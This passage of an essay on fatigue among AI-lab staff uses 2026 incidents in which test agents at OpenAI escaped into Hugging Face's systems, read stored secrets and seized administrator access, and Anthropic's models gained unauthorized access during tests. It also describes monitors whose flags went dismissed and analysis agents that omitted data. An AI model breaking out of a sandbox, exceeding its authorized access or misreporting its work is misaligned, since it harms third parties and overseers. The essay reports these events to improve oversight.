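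AI tools may be increasing the amount of code that engineers have to check. TweakTown cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by its model Claude. An engineer who read every line as carefully as before would have eight times as much to read. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who says that supervising AI agents makes him need more sleep and that four hours of this work a day is a realistic pace. His explanation, that the AI does the easy work and leaves him with the difficult decisions, is plausible, though he is only one person. If he is right, a 13-hour day of this work would mentally tire even someone who slept well.

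### Evaluators and the volume of text

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for the nonprofit METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

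Nobody could read all the transcripts. Reading one million tokens takes about 50 hours, assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. If every transcript were only that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read the whole set. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and gave most of the analysis to AI agents.

The agents helped a great deal, but they also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for the investigators to read. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They also had no time to read much of the analysis from several searches, including one for agents evading security checks. Tired people are especially likely to miss errors in such text.

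Anthropic had a similar problem by spring 2026, when it was producing training tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for a person to judge, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Fatigue can cause this mistake, but so can a backlog, vague criteria or a monitor that has raised too many false alarms before.

More rest would not have helped staff find problems in transcripts that nobody was reviewing. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic said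 that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Alert evaluators using those audits could still have missed it.

### On-call staff and the speed of an attack

On-call security staff work in the conditions closest to those of the hazardous trades. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. All of this could have happened between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

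Earlier, on June 27, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

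OpenAI has since changed how it handles such alerts. The most serious ones now page staff at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. These are good rules for people who may be half asleep, because doubt leads to a pause. But people often think poorly for half an hour or so after waking, which is about as long as they have to assess the alert. Frequent false alarms would also break up the sleep of the staff who most need to be alert.

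### Executives and the release decision

Top executives at the largest developers reportedly work some of the longest weeks, but their jobs don't depend on quick reactions. The laboratory evidence is also most limited for their kind of work, because the main meta-analysis left out decision making. A tired executive might give too little weight to a late warning, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

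Whether a company can reverse a bad decision depends on how it releases the model. It can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, although it can't undo what users have already done with it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, other people can keep copies indefinitely. Executives also affect everyone else's fatigue, because they set the launch date.

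### What the incident reports say about fatigue

OpenAI's report gives the times of many events to the minute but does not mention tiredness, working hours or how many people were on duty. METR's investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, which was outside their agreed scope. Anthropic's post of August 31 does not mention tiredness or hours either. It mentions staffing only when it describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, months before the company disclosed the incidents. For that effort, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

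The timing of the incidents doesn't establish whether fatigue played a part. The intrusion ran from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13, and the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also came on weekends. On July 19, monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a host machine. The report doesn't explain the gap, which the responders may have spent investigating. It also doesn't give their location, so the local time is unknown.

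A simpler explanation for the intrusion's weekend timing is that the agents attacked when they were able to. They began exchanging messages on Wednesday, July 8, and found working Hugging Face passwords on Friday. OpenAI's account lists no internal alert during those three days, so even an attentive on-call engineer may have had nothing to respond to.

The reports therefore provide no evidence either way about whether tired staff contributed to the incidents. An NTSB investigator would start by asking about the recent sleep of the person who gave the advice on June 27. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it could ask the same question.

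### Arguments against the comparison

The best argument against the comparison is probably that a developer can postpone a release, while a crew in the air has to land. Companies have shown that they can delay work. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, and paused its riskier training for several weeks after the summer's incidents. But someone has to notice a reason to stop. The Hugging Face intrusion also happened during a test, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

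Automated tests don't get tired, unlike human testers on a night shift. But Anthropic's reviewers and METR's investigators both had trouble keeping up with the machines' output. Automation protects against fatigue best when it can act without a person, as OpenAI's planned shutdown system would.

Review by several people also helps, but less if they are all in the same sprint. Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each miss 10% of serious problems, independently, so 1% get past both. If fatigue raises each reviewer's miss rate to 20%, 4% get past both, which is four times as many. A crunch tires every reviewer at once, which is a reason to keep at least one of them out of it.

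Lost sleep harms reasoning less than it harms vigilance, so researchers designing an experiment may cope fairly well with a few short nights. Reading logs and watching for alerts depend on vigilance, so they suffer more. The experiment with Italian students suggested that programming needs both reasoning and vigilance.

Some well-paid people clearly choose to work long hours, and that matters for whether their employer is treating them fairly. But willing workers still need sleep, and the people whom their mistakes might harm have not agreed to the risk. Workers also don't always have a free choice. According to TweakTown, a former Meta employee told the BBC that people moved to AI teams had to accept the move or quit, although this concerned the transfer and not the hours.

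### Limits that developers could borrow

Nuclear plants are a useful model because they have crunches too. When a reactor shuts down for refueling, staff work long hours to restart it on schedule. Rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2008 limit operators, security officers and people who maintain important safety equipment to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days. A plant can give people fewer days off during the first 60 days of a shutdown, but these limits still apply.

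A plant can waive the work-hour limits for one person at a time. A manager must decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety or security problem, and a supervisor must assess the worker face to face. The plant records its reasons and reports its waivers to the regulator every year. In a launch week, someone working 12.9 hours a day would reach the 72-hour limit seven and a half hours into the sixth day. Meeting a release date would not justify a waiver, but responding to an attack in progress might.

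Some software companies already limit on-call duty. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends that engineers spend no more than a quarter of their time on call and handle no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift. Keeping two people on call at all times within the first limit takes a team of at least eight. During a six-week sprint, these limits would stop one engineer from carrying the pager every night, but they would not limit the rest of her work. They are also voluntary, so managers can drop them when they are most needed.

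European law would affect a launch mainly through its required rest periods. Employees in Britain and some EU countries can agree to exceed the 48-hour weekly average, but they keep the 11 hours of daily rest and the weekly day off. These rest rules normally limit a week to six 13-hour days, or 78 hours. Six such weeks in a row would still meet the 48-hour average over 17 weeks if the other 11 weeks averaged less than 32 hours. The law makes exceptions for senior managers and others who control their own time, so it may not cover executives or some researchers.

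American federal law only makes long hours more expensive, by requiring overtime pay after 40 hours a week, and well-paid software engineers are usually exempt even from that.

| Limit | 90 hours over seven days | 90 hours over six days | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rules | Illegal, over 72 hours | Illegal, and too little daily rest | The plant, with a recorded safety reason |
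| Google's on-call guidance | Allowed | Allowed | The company |
| EU rest periods | Daily rest just long enough, but normally no legal day off | Illegal, nine hours of rest instead of 11 | Governments, within limits set by EU law |
| US federal law for exempt staff | Legal | Legal | No limit to relax |

The nuclear rules would change a launch week the most, and developers could adopt them without waiting for a law. On-call security staff and evaluators would be a sensible place to start, because their work depends most on attention. But the ROSTERS trial and IndiGo's cancellations showed that shortening hours without enough staff can cause problems. If a 72-hour cap applied to ten evaluators who each worked 90 hours a week, the team would lose 180 hours a week, which is as much as two and a half people could work under the cap.

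A developer, unlike a hospital, can make up for shorter hours by launching later. Work that takes six weeks at 90 hours a week would take the same people seven and a half weeks at 72 hours. The delay would be shorter if the last hours of a 90-hour week produce as little as they did in British munitions factories.
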